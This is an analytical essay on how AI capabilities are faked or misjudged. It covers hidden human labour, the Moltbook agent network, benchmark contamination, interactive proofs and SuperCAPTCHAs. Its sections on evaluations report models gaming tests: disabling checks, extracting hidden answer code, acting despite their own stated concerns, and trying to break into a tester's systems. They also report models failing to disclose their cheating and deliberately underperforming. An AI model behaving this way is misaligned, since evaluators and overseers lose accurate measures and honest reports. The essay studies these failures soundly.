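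Programs on an ordinary laptop now play much better than Deep Blue did, so a "too sophisticated" move no longer suggests that a human chose it. A grandmaster secretly helping a modern chess program would, if anything, make it play worse.

Still, Kasparov's request for the logs was reasonable. Deep Blue examined far more positions each second than any person could, but that didn't rule out a person overriding it once or twice in a game. Someone who makes a few important decisions is much harder to detect than someone who does all the work.

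### Human labour sold as AI

Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People* describes several modern products with people behind them. One came from x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's later xAI), which advertised an automated assistant that scheduled meetings by email. Bloomberg reported in 2016 that human trainers were reviewing almost all incoming messages. Email scheduling is easy to fake with hidden workers because nobody expects an instant reply and the work takes no unusual skill.

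Amazon's Just Walk Out is a less clear case. Shoppers took goods from the shelves and left, and the system billed them automatically. The Information reported that more than 1,000 workers in India had trained the system and checked some of its sales. An anonymous source said 1,000 transactions needed as many as 700 human reviews. Amazon disputed this account. It said far fewer people were involved and argued that human reviewers are common in AI systems that need to be accurate.

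Even if the figure of 700 is right, it doesn't show that people did 70 percent of the work, because a reviewer who confirms a correct bill adds little. It would be more useful to know how many bills would have been wrong without reviewers, since in those cases people did the job the machine failed to do.

The third case was a 2024 comedy special, supposedly the work of a program trained on the late comedian George Carlin's routines. When Carlin's estate threatened to sue, one of the creators admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes. The speed of the work didn't matter, because the audience saw only the finished recording.

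The truth about these products seems to have come from reporters, an insider and a legal threat, not from product tests. That isn't surprising, because a person can usually pass a test of scheduling, shopping or joke writing. The companies' motives also differed. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, told Scientific American that some companies use hidden workers as a stopgap until the automation improves. These companies may start out optimistic, but they mislead customers for as long as they describe the service as automatic.

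### Moltbook

Moltbook was probably the nearest thing to a faked singularity so far. It was a social network for AI agents, launched by the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht in late January 2026, and it looked like Reddit. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model operate a user's computer and start tasks on a schedule.

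Within days, accounts on Moltbook were debating whether they were conscious, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and discussing a private language. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Elon Musk said the launch marked the "very early stages of the singularity". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had recently seen, and later called it a "dumpster fire".

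The security company Wiz then examined the site and, within minutes, found a key in the site's public code that gave anyone full access to the database (*Hacking Moltbook*). Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 human owners. Owners could register any number of agents, and the site didn't check that an agent was an AI. A person could post as an agent with a simple web request, take over anyone else's agent, or rewrite existing posts. Wiz's Gal Nagli concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

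The number of agents was the easiest thing to fake. Nagli told reporters that he had used his own agent to register a million accounts. If the site's total of 1.5 million included them, his test accounted for about two-thirds of it, and the other owners had about 29 agents each instead of 88. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the site's first 40 days, found that only about 121,000 accounts had posted, or 8 percent of the total.

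The ratio of agents to owners doesn't show who wrote the posts, though, because even an agent that works unattended for months has an owner. A post on Moltbook could come from a person, from an agent whose owner had just told it what to say, or from an agent following general instructions. Some of the most alarming material may not have come from the site. Harlan Stewart of MIRI traced several viral screenshots to people's marketing accounts or to posts that didn't exist.

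Even the agents that ran unattended had something like a script. Moltbook's instructions suggested that they share something they had helped their human with, or start a discussion about life as an agent. OpenClaw's standard personality file included the line "You're becoming someone." Ethan Mollick of the University of Pennsylvania pointed out that language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit and science fiction, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will naturally write Reddit-style comments full of ideas from stories about AI.

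*On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's view that even the bots' own posts were "more puppetry than autonomy". That seems roughly right about the posts' topics but too strong about their wording, because an owner who sets up an agent's personality doesn't choose each sentence it later writes.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the agents behaved very little like a society. About 91 percent of those who started a discussion never returned to it, and only 3.3 percent of the links between accounts went both ways, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human networks. When the site changed a firm rule, such as a limit on posting, the agents' behaviour changed at once. They mostly ignored advice, such as to vote for good posts, until the site added it to the checklist they ran through on each visit.

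Even if every post on Moltbook had been spontaneous, the site would have shown only that many agents can talk to one another. It did not involve a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, as an intelligence explosion would.

### Telling agents from people by their timing

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which accounts were acting on their own. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more. An agent that follows this schedule should post fairly regularly, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li therefore calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap.

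Suppose one account leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours between posts, and another leaves gaps of 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 14 hours. Both average four hours, but the first has a coefficient of variation of about 0.18 and the second about 1.4. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The data covered fourteen days and included 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts. Only accounts with at least five posts had enough gaps between posts to measure.

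| Timing of posts | Accounts | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| In between (0.5 to 1.0) | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular (above 1.0) | 5,387 | 54.8% |
| Too few posts to classify | 46,094 | |

Li then looked for the first account to post about each of six viral topics. The first posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from irregular accounts, and the first anti-human post came from an account in the middle group. Li couldn't classify the timing of the other two. Li concluded that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", partly because no clearly autonomous account had started any of them.

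That last fact is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 15.3 percent of the classified accounts were regular. Four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The method's main weakness is that software can also post at irregular intervals. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of their study, and 99 had irregular timing, though they were plainly automated. The busiest had posted or commented 58,995 times, typically 0.012 seconds apart. A program that sends a burst of messages and then waits for hours has a high coefficient of variation, as does a person who posts during lunch. The comparison isn't exact, because Li used only posts and ignored gaps under a second, but it shows that irregular timing is poor evidence of a human author.

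In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) makes the same objection and suggests ordinary causes, such as an agent replying to a mention or its owner's laptop shutting down. One agent, eudaemon_0, posted comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart. A fast typist would need about five minutes to type them. Lewis's evidence rules out someone typing each comment just before it appeared, but someone could still have told the agent what to write about or queued up finished text.

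The two studies seem to disagree about one important post. Li identifies the first post about consciousness as a discussion of error correction in several fields, and considers it too sophisticated for an untrained system. An agent called Dominus apparently wrote the post, judging by the titles Lewis cites. That night, Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, which suggests that software was running the account. The quality of the writing is weak evidence either way, because language models routinely write sophisticated posts.

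Li tested the method mainly against a shutdown after the security breach, when the site reset every agent's login. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing. Li takes this as a sign that people returned first. But elsewhere Li explains a later rise in regular accounts by saying that autonomous agents needed no manual help and resumed before the people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

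The shutdown dates also conflict. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated times, from January 31 to February 3, are about 68 hours apart. A start on February 1, which Li also mentions, would fit 44 hours. Either way, the site should have been offline for all of February 2, yet Li counts 101 comments from a group of four accounts on that day, and Lewis quotes a post from the same day. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

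The evidence about those four accounts is stronger. They produced 32 percent of the comments Li collected up to February 5, nearly all of them on that one day. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. One operator running a script would explain this well, although the comments varied more than Li expected from a single operator. So someone could make an agent society look far busier than it was without writing the comments by hand.

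Regular timing doesn't prove that an agent is autonomous either, because a person can write posts in advance and schedule them every four hours. Li acknowledges this and has no set of accounts whose real operators are known. Other researchers leave the question open. For example, *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports an account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, which suggests automation, but does not check whether all the accounts it studied were non-human.

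### When hidden people are not enough

Hidden people can supply human-level work at human speed, so faking AI this way gets harder as the claimed speed, volume or skill rises. Someone typing at 60 words a minute needs about 17 minutes for a 1,000-word answer, so a customer who gets one in ten seconds can be fairly sure that nobody typed it after reading the question.

A fake AI service can answer more questions by hiring more hidden staff, but this soon becomes impractical. If a service answers 10 million questions a day and each would take a person five minutes, a fake would need more than 100,000 people working eight-hour shifts, all of whom would have to keep the secret. Tests can also rule out human solvers by asking more questions than people could feasibly answer. Adding staff does much less to increase skill, since a group of average chess players won't beat a master like Philidor.

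Hidden human work can sometimes pass for advanced AI. Suppose a mathematician spends six years on a famous problem and, instead of publishing the proof, sells it to an AI company. The company announces that its model found the proof overnight. Other mathematicians could check every line without discovering the fraud, because the proof is correct and new. The claimed speed is false, but nobody outside the company saw the work being done. The fraud would be much harder if outsiders chose the problem and timed the work, and harder still if they asked for fifty such proofs in different fields.

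Undisclosed conventional software can also be faster and more skilled than any person. A company could connect a weak chatbot to the chess program Stockfish and advertise a general intelligence that beats every grandmaster. The system really would play chess that well, but it wouldn't be generally intelligent. A tester could check for this by changing one rule of the game, which a general system should handle but an ordinary chess program probably couldn't.

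People can also make a few decisions and leave the rest to a machine, as Kasparov suspected. This avoids most of the limits on speed and volume. On Moltbook, an owner could spend a minute telling an agent to preach a new religion, and the agent could then write sermons all night.

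## Can test results misstate what a system can do?

Some false evidence comes from people who believe it themselves. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, apparently had complete faith in his horse, Clever Hans. By 1904 Hans seemed able to add, read and tell the date, answering by tapping a hoof. A commission that included a circus manager and a zoo director watched him and found no trick.

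The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions one at a time. Hans could answer strangers while von Osten was away, so the two had no secret code. But Hans nearly always failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans also failed when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst eventually noticed that questioners, without realizing it, leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up when the taps reached the right number, which was when Hans stopped.

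Hans was skilled at reading people, not at arithmetic. The commission had looked for fraud, but there wasn't any. Pfungst found the error by varying whether anyone else knew the answer, which shouldn't matter to a horse that can add.

### Four ways to get too high a score

A model's score can also depend on something other than the ability being tested, such as whether the model has already seen the questions, which is called contamination. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) offers some indirect evidence of this because it has new questions every year. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, points out that people did better on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while models did worse. Perhaps the 2024 questions were in the models' training data. This is only suggestive, since a year's exams have just 30 questions and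 the questions that are easy for people aren't always easy for models.

A model with internet access can also look up the answers during the test, even if the questions were kept out of its training data. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and checked each apparent case of successful cheating by hand. On Cybench, a set of 40 problems from past hacking contests, they found three cases of GPT-5 and one of o3 using a solution posted online.

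Developers can raise a score by choosing the best of many attempts. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, but chance moved each one's score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead would have been real. Testing only the winner again would show how much of its lead was due to quality rather than chance.

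Tuning a model to a known test has a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different amounts of Arena data. On a test built from Arena questions, the version trained without Arena data won 23.5 percent of its comparisons, while the version trained on the most won 49.9 percent. They think such gains reflect adaptation to the Arena more than general quality.

Students also prepare for specific tests. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice for the SAT, a US college entrance exam, adds 115 points to a student's score. The student has probably learned some mathematics as well as some exam technique. A model tuned for a test may also gain some of both, so it is hard to say how much its score overstates its ability.

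Finally, a model can exploit the scoring. In one of CAISI's tests, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in a program fail, but it disabled the check instead. Hamin and Edelman found that the model had passed 5 of 498 coding tasks in ways like this, which inflated its score by about one percentage point.

### How often do models cheat?

Cheating mattered far more when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon therefore depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating.

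| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. The usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, seems the most sensible, but it could understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly.

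The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, where the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones.

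When asked, the models didn't reliably report their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left the cheating out, though in other cases it was quite open. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took them anyway. AISI's staff read transcripts before they publish a score, but they can only remove the cheating they recognise.

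In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of cheating in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives the rates:

| Model | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Even the lowest rate may be too high for some uses. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If an agent had 100 independent chances a day and took 0.8 percent of them, it would cheat at least once on about 55 percent of days.

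Cheating rates also depend on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety, Opus 5.5 had an 11 percent probability of cheating and Grok 78 percent. Opus cheated much less than Grok on both tests, but neither test shows how much cheating inflates a model's scores on other benchmarks, because many attempts to cheat fail. For instance, every model in CAISI's logs tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench problem, and none of the guesses was right.

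### Potemkin understanding

A model could also pass an exam honestly, on questions it had never seen, and still lack the understanding that the exam is supposed to test. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, name this problem after Potemkin villages, which had elaborate fronts and nothing behind them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept.
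2. This is enough for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.
3. Examiners can therefore find a small set of questions, a "keystone", that nobody with a misunderstanding would get entirely right.
4. A model may misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, so it could get the keystone right without having the concept.

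To test whether models can use the concepts they define, researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2 percent of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed at a reported rate of 55 percent in classifying examples and 40 percent in writing or editing them. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the verse didn't rhyme.

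The 55 percent failure rate on classification means the models got about 28 percent of the questions wrong. The task was yes-or-no, and the paper doubles the error rate so that random guessing counts as 100 percent failure. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the doubling and halves all three rates, although the paper reports doubling only those where guessing would be right half the time. The paper's standard errors support its account. Each model wrote about 30 examples, so an undoubled failure rate of 40 percent would have a standard error of about 9 points, which matches the paper, while a 20 percent rate doubled to 40 would have a standard error of about 15 points.

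The critic's better point is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and many people who can define a sonnet couldn't write one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply only that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make some of the mistakes the models made. Without human scores on the same tasks, the 40 percent doesn't show that models misunderstand concepts in a way people never do. The critic concedes that people would probably fail less often than the models did.

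The seven models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from late 2026. Newer models gave mixed results in a related part of the paper, where each model judged its own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2 percent of the time. But on a wider set of questions, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o.

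The nearest recent evidence is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), which tested whether models could spot definitions that had been made false. All the models missed the same 69. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model rejected, apparently because the reasoning models filled in the missing part from their own knowledge. Accepting a false definition for that reason is a real failure, but it is different from not knowing what the term means.

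### The Illusion of Thinking

Shojaee and colleagues wanted to avoid contaminated exams, so they used puzzles they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which need 31 moves, but its accuracy was close to zero with eight or more, which need at least 255.

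Other reasoning models also collapsed on this puzzle and three others once the puzzles became hard enough. As the puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the models began to reason less, even though they had plenty of their allowance left. They did no better when the prompt included the algorithm and they only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that reasoning models might face fundamental barriers.

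*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that listing thousands of moves tests a model's ability to produce long output more than its reasoning. When the models could instead write a program that printed the moves, they solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy. A full list for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, and the Apple team allowed at most 64,000 tokens, or fewer than two per move, so no model could have written it out. But the token limit doesn't explain the failures at eight disks. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have produced it from memory.

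Occasional errors explain more of the apparent collapse in accuracy. A solver that gets each move right 99 percent of the time will finish the five-disk puzzle on 73 percent of attempts and the eight-disk puzzle on only 8 percent, even though its skill at each move is the same. Such errors wouldn't explain why the models cut their reasoning short, or why Claude failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

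*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the larger versions of that puzzle had no solution, so the models could only fail. The 11-move version can be solved. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tried to avoid both objections by using only the Tower of Hanoi, which is always solvable, with at most eight disks. It still put the limit for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 at roughly seven or eight disks.

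Newer models can solve much larger puzzles, at least in Blocks World, another of Apple's puzzles, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which models of GPT-5's generation solved versions with up to 477 blocks. In their own tests at Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plan for some puzzles in which it had to find and stack more than 100 particular blocks. When they disguised the puzzles as abstract graphs, it began to fail at around 90 blocks and failed consistently above 150.

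Bohnet and colleagues say that when the model succeeds, its plans are always the shortest possible. But they also report that it solved about 58 percent of this set and found the shortest plan for only 21 percent, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Either way, models can still fail on large enough puzzles, but the size at which they fail has increased greatly since early 2025. This counts against the view that the original collapse showed a fundamental barrier.

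*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* describes a recurring pattern in arguments like Apple's. The critic grants that models do impressive things in practice, finds a toy problem they fail, and concludes that the impressive things weren't what they seemed. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that such a failure proves that a model lacks an ability only if abilities are all-or-nothing; someone who makes a mistake in a long multiplication, for example, can still multiply.

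### What the countermeasures leave open

Testers can keep their questions private, which makes contamination and tuning harder, but a model can still exploit the scoring. CAISI used a non-public version of a test in which models had to exploit a known software flaw, and several models got the points without using the flaw. Outsiders also can't check whether private questions are fair or solvable.

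Testers can also write new tasks for every test. In *The Token Games* (2026), models compete by setting puzzles for one another. GPT-5.4 solved 450 of 455 (98.9 percent), while the much older GPT-4o solved 127 of 611 (20.8 percent). The two didn't face the same puzzles, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from memorised answers. New puzzles in a familiar format can still reward practice with that format, and the puzzle-setter's skill limits how hard they can be.

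Testers can also alter a well-known problem. Roitblat discusses a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Thirty-one dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares, because the missing squares are the same colour and each domino covers one square of each colour. If the tester instead removes two corners on the same side, which have different colours, the dominoes can cover the board. A model that has only memorised the famous answer will get this version wrong.

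*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) is a study of how familiar puzzles can mislead models. The best model, o3, solved 89 of 149 altered puzzles, about 60 percent. That score is hard to interpret alone, because altering a puzzle can also make it harder. Testers need the model's score on the original puzzles, and preferably people's scores on both versions. The models in the study are more than a year old.

Tests based on real work are harder to memorise and closer to what customers want, but agents can still cheat on them. The Center for AI Safety's researchers first noticed this cheating on the Remote Labor Index, their test of paid freelance projects. For example, an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering, and a client who sees only the picture could easily accept it.

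Even when a model passes a test honestly, it may not have used the ability the test seems to measure. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96 percent of a set of picture mazes at medium reasoning effort but only 15 percent with reasoning switched off. The paper concludes that high accuracy on mazes doesn't imply visual planning. That hardly matters to someone who just wants a way through the maze, but it matters a good deal to someone using the score as evidence that the model can guide a robot.

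### Why tests can't prove generality

Suppose a system passes 300 tasks picked at random from a long list. If it would fail 1 percent of the tasks on that list, it would have about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300, so the testers can be fairly confident that its failure rate on the list is below 1 percent. But they have learned little about tasks that aren't on the list, and no list can include every task.

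Roitblat goes further and calls it a logical fallacy to infer general intelligence from a passed test. A general intelligence would pass, but so might a system that used some other method. For the ARC-AGI puzzles, he imagines people working through the possible patterns in advance and labeling each one with its rule, so that the model would only have to report their answers.

Roitblat is right that passing a test doesn't prove a system is general, but it can still be evidence. Suppose a general system would pass a test 90 percent of the time and a narrow one 30 percent. A pass then triples the odds that the system is general rather than narrow. If the answers have leaked and the narrow system would also pass 90 percent of the time, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. Private questions and altered problems help because they make it harder for the narrow system to pass. Roitblat also says that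 models can solve story problems because their training data include similar ones. That can't fully explain how GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, because nobody had solved it before.

Failing a test can be more decisive than passing one. *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence* (Šprogar, 2025) proposes twelve requirements and a public test for each. In Šprogar's view, a system that fails any of the tests is not an AGI, but one that passes them all may not be an AGI either, since somebody could have designed it specifically to pass them.

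This works only if the requirements are necessary, and some are doubtful. One requires that the same inputs always leave the system in the same internal state. A system that made slightly random choices would fail this requirement, but few people would call it unintelligent for that reason. A failure also has to come from a limit of the system, so failing an unsolvable puzzle doesn't count. And if AGI means matching people on *most* tasks, one failure doesn't rule it out. Testers would have to find failures across a substantial share of what people can do.

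### When a low score hides ability

A system may also recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found the model was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to say it was being tested. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may only have mentioned them less. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

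Some models have also deliberately underperformed. In experiments Apollo Research published in 2024, several did worse on arithmetic when they had reason to think a high score would count against them. The situations were artificial and don't show how often this happens in ordinary testing.

A system can also score low without meaning to. GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness than with the adapter, and there is no sign that it was holding back. Because a capable system can score low either on purpose or because of how it is tested, and a weak system can't simply choose to do well, a low score is weaker evidence of low ability than a high score on a secure test is of high ability.

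## Can people verify abilities greater than their own?

Most tests of AI need an answer key, which somebody has to work out first. This becomes a problem once a system can answer questions that no person can. But people can often recognise a right answer that they could never have found themselves.

### Hard to solve, easy to check

A sudoku that takes an hour to solve takes a minute or two to check. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that this gap varies a lot between tasks. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. People can sometimes widen the gap by preparing. A programmer with a good set of test cases, for example, can check a new program in seconds without reading the code.

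Factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a larger number, is far harder than checking the answer. Someone factoring 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on has to test 23 primes to find that it equals 83 × 97, but can check that answer with one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get longer. Diehl's *Hypothetical Divine Signatures* gives the example of RSA-129, a 129-digit number published as a challenge in 1977. Nobody factored it until 1994, when a large network of computers did. Its two factors have 64 and 65 digits, so checking them by hand takes 4,160 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding, perhaps a day's work.

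Announcing the factors of a huge number doesn't prove a superhuman ability if the claimant could have chosen the number. Suppose a company picks two secret primes of 10,000 digits each, multiplies them, and publishes the 20,000-digit product. A week later it announces that its AI has found the factors. Anyone can confirm the multiplication, and no known method could have factored the number on existing computers. But the company only had to find two large primes and multiply them, which an ordinary computer can do.

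Diehl's essay overlooks this when it suggests that a god could sign a scripture by including a 20,000-digit number together with its two prime factors. This would still be astonishing in an ancient text, because nobody then had a computer to find the primes, but it would show almost nothing if it came from someone alive today.

The same trick works with words. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Measuring ASI* proposes that a superintelligence should set people an exam with questions that no expert can answer but whose answers anyone can check. When the blog's author tried this in early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro set the task of finding a 20-word sentence from the first letter of each word, the sentence's Scrabble score and the sum of its character codes. Nobody could have worked out the sentence from those clues, but Gemini only had to write a sentence and add up the letters to make the puzzle.

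The author then added a rule that the AI must be able to solve its own exam without the key. This helps only if the AI has no access to the key, which is hard for an outsider to confirm when the model runs on a company's own computers. It's simpler for the verifier to set the problem and keep the answer secret. One reader suggested asking the AI to factor a 616-digit number. A correct answer would be impressive, but it would be stronger evidence of skill at factoring, or of a good quantum computer, than of general intelligence.

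Some claims can't be verified by checking a short answer, even when the verifier chooses the question. Diehl suggests asking for the greatest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere in 100 dimensions, and using the spheres' positions to check the answer. In three dimensions the answer is 12. Anyone can check an arrangement of 12 spheres, but this shows only that 12 fit, not that a thirteenth wouldn't. A claim that something doesn't exist usually needs a proof, and a superintelligence's proof might be too long for anyone to read.

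### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have found a way to avoid reading some of these long proofs. The verifier instead asks the prover questions that the prover couldn't have predicted. Shieber borrowed this idea to defend the Turing test, but it works best in mathematics, where both sides can state their claims exactly.

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other. A prover who says that two graphs are isomorphic can simply give the relabelling. A prover who says that they aren't has nothing similar to show. With 50 dots there are about 3 × 10^64 possible relabellings, and the claim is that every one of them fails. The two sides can settle it like this:

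1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier relabels that graph's dots at random and sends the scrambled version to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin toss, and they repeat the process with a new toss and a new scramble.

Suppose one graph is a star, with a central dot joined to three others, and the other is four dots joined in a row. If the verifier sends the lines 2–4, 4–1 and 4–3, the prover can tell it's the star because dot 4 touches every line.

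If the graphs really differ, a strong enough prover will be right every time. If they are isomorphic, the scrambled version could equally well have come from either, so even a superintelligence could only guess. A prover who can't tell two different graphs apart also has to guess. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

The verifier doesn't need to know whether the graphs differ. It only has to toss a coin and shuffle some labels. But the coin toss has to stay secret. A prover who had broken into the verifier's computer could pass every round without looking at the graphs. (Ordinary software can already tell most graphs apart, so this particular test wouldn't identify a superintelligence.)

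In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer with limited memory, even if it needs longer than the age of the universe. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time checks an answer by questioning an arbitrarily powerful prover, with a tiny chance of error. "Limited" here means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The result is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs and PSPACE is the class that can be answered with limited memory.

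One such question is which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. An interactive proof can convince the verifier that one player can beat every defence. Losing a game to the prover would show only that the prover was the better player.

The method turns the question into a claim about an enormous sum, and the verifier can check that claim without computing the sum. As a small example, suppose the prover claims that the values of 3x + 2xy + y add up to 10 over the four combinations in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

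1. The prover adds up the two cases for y and sends what remains, 8x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 9, add up to 10.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The formula gives 41, so the prover now has to show that the two cases for y add up to 41 when x is 5.
3. The prover sends 15 + 11y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 are 15 and 26, which do add up to 41.
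4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7, and the formula gives 92. The verifier puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original expression and also gets 92.

A prover who claimed the wrong total would have to send a wrong formula in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the verifier picks x at random from a million numbers, the wrong formula has at most a one in a million chance of giving the right value. Otherwise the prover has another false claim to defend, and the verifier can check the last claim without the prover's help. Adding up the four cases would have been quicker here, but with 100 variables there would be about 10^30 cases and only 100 rounds of questions.

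A weak verifier can therefore, in principle, check a far stronger prover. But the theorem puts no limit on the prover's work, so proving an answer this way may be much harder than finding it. The theorem also applies only to mathematically exact questions, which excludes questions like "Will this treaty last?"

### Yampolskiy's SuperCAPTCHA

In the graph example, a verifier who follows the rules learns only that the graphs differ, because it already knew the answer to every question it asked. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. In *AI-Complete CAPTCHAs as Zero Knowledge Proofs of Access*, Yampolskiy (2012) tries to do something similar for superintelligence. He imagines a lone inventor who has built one and wants the credit, but fears that a government or company would steal it if anyone saw it.

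A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Yampolskiy's "SuperCAPTCHA" uses an "AI-complete" problem, which supposedly takes human-level intelligence to solve, and requires more solutions than all of humanity could produce in the time allowed. In his main example, a task that needs 50 billion hours of human work is finished in one hour. The roughly 7 billion people then alive could have done at most 7 billion hours of work in that time, so a machine must have done most of it.

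Nobody could grade that much work, so people check random parts of it. If 10 percent of the answers were bad, 44 random checks would find at least one bad answer about 99 percent of the time.

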